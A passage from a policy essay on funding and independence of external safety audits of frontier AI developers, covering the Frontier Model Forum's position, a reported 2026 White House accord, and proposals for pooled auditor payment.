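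Weil acknowledges this limit and would keep public oversight for extreme risks. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then monitor one another and might set up a mutual insurance company. The industry would again be checking itself, but the insurer's members would have more money at stake than contributors to the AI Safety Fund do.

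### What developers have accepted

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside testing but leaves most of the control with developers. It says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but do not replace it. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, choosing the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum also says developers should give assessors only the information they need.

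The Frontier Model Forum gives some good reasons for caution. A company's own staff know its systems best, few outside organisations can evaluate them securely, and the field lacks technical standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety. But a developer that controls the timing of an evaluation can leave the evaluator too little time to find a problem. Limiting that control would not require outsiders to take over the company's internal testing.

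The Forum lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, but it leaves sustainable funding to future work and proposes no rule on who should pay. It also accepts that sufficiently independent employees of a developer could carry out some open-ended assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal audit teams, on their own, as too close to the company to provide credible assurance.

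Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

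The commitment to hire auditors lets each company choose and pay its own, unless more detailed terms provide otherwise. Kalkar and colleagues treat the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation and warn that this could devalue independent verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* had called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. The six companies are supposed to have hired theirs by the same date.

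The six companies in the accord could still move to a better arrangement without waiting for a law, by agreeing to pay into one account and let an outside body assign their auditors. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding, so it has good reason to suggest this to the other five.
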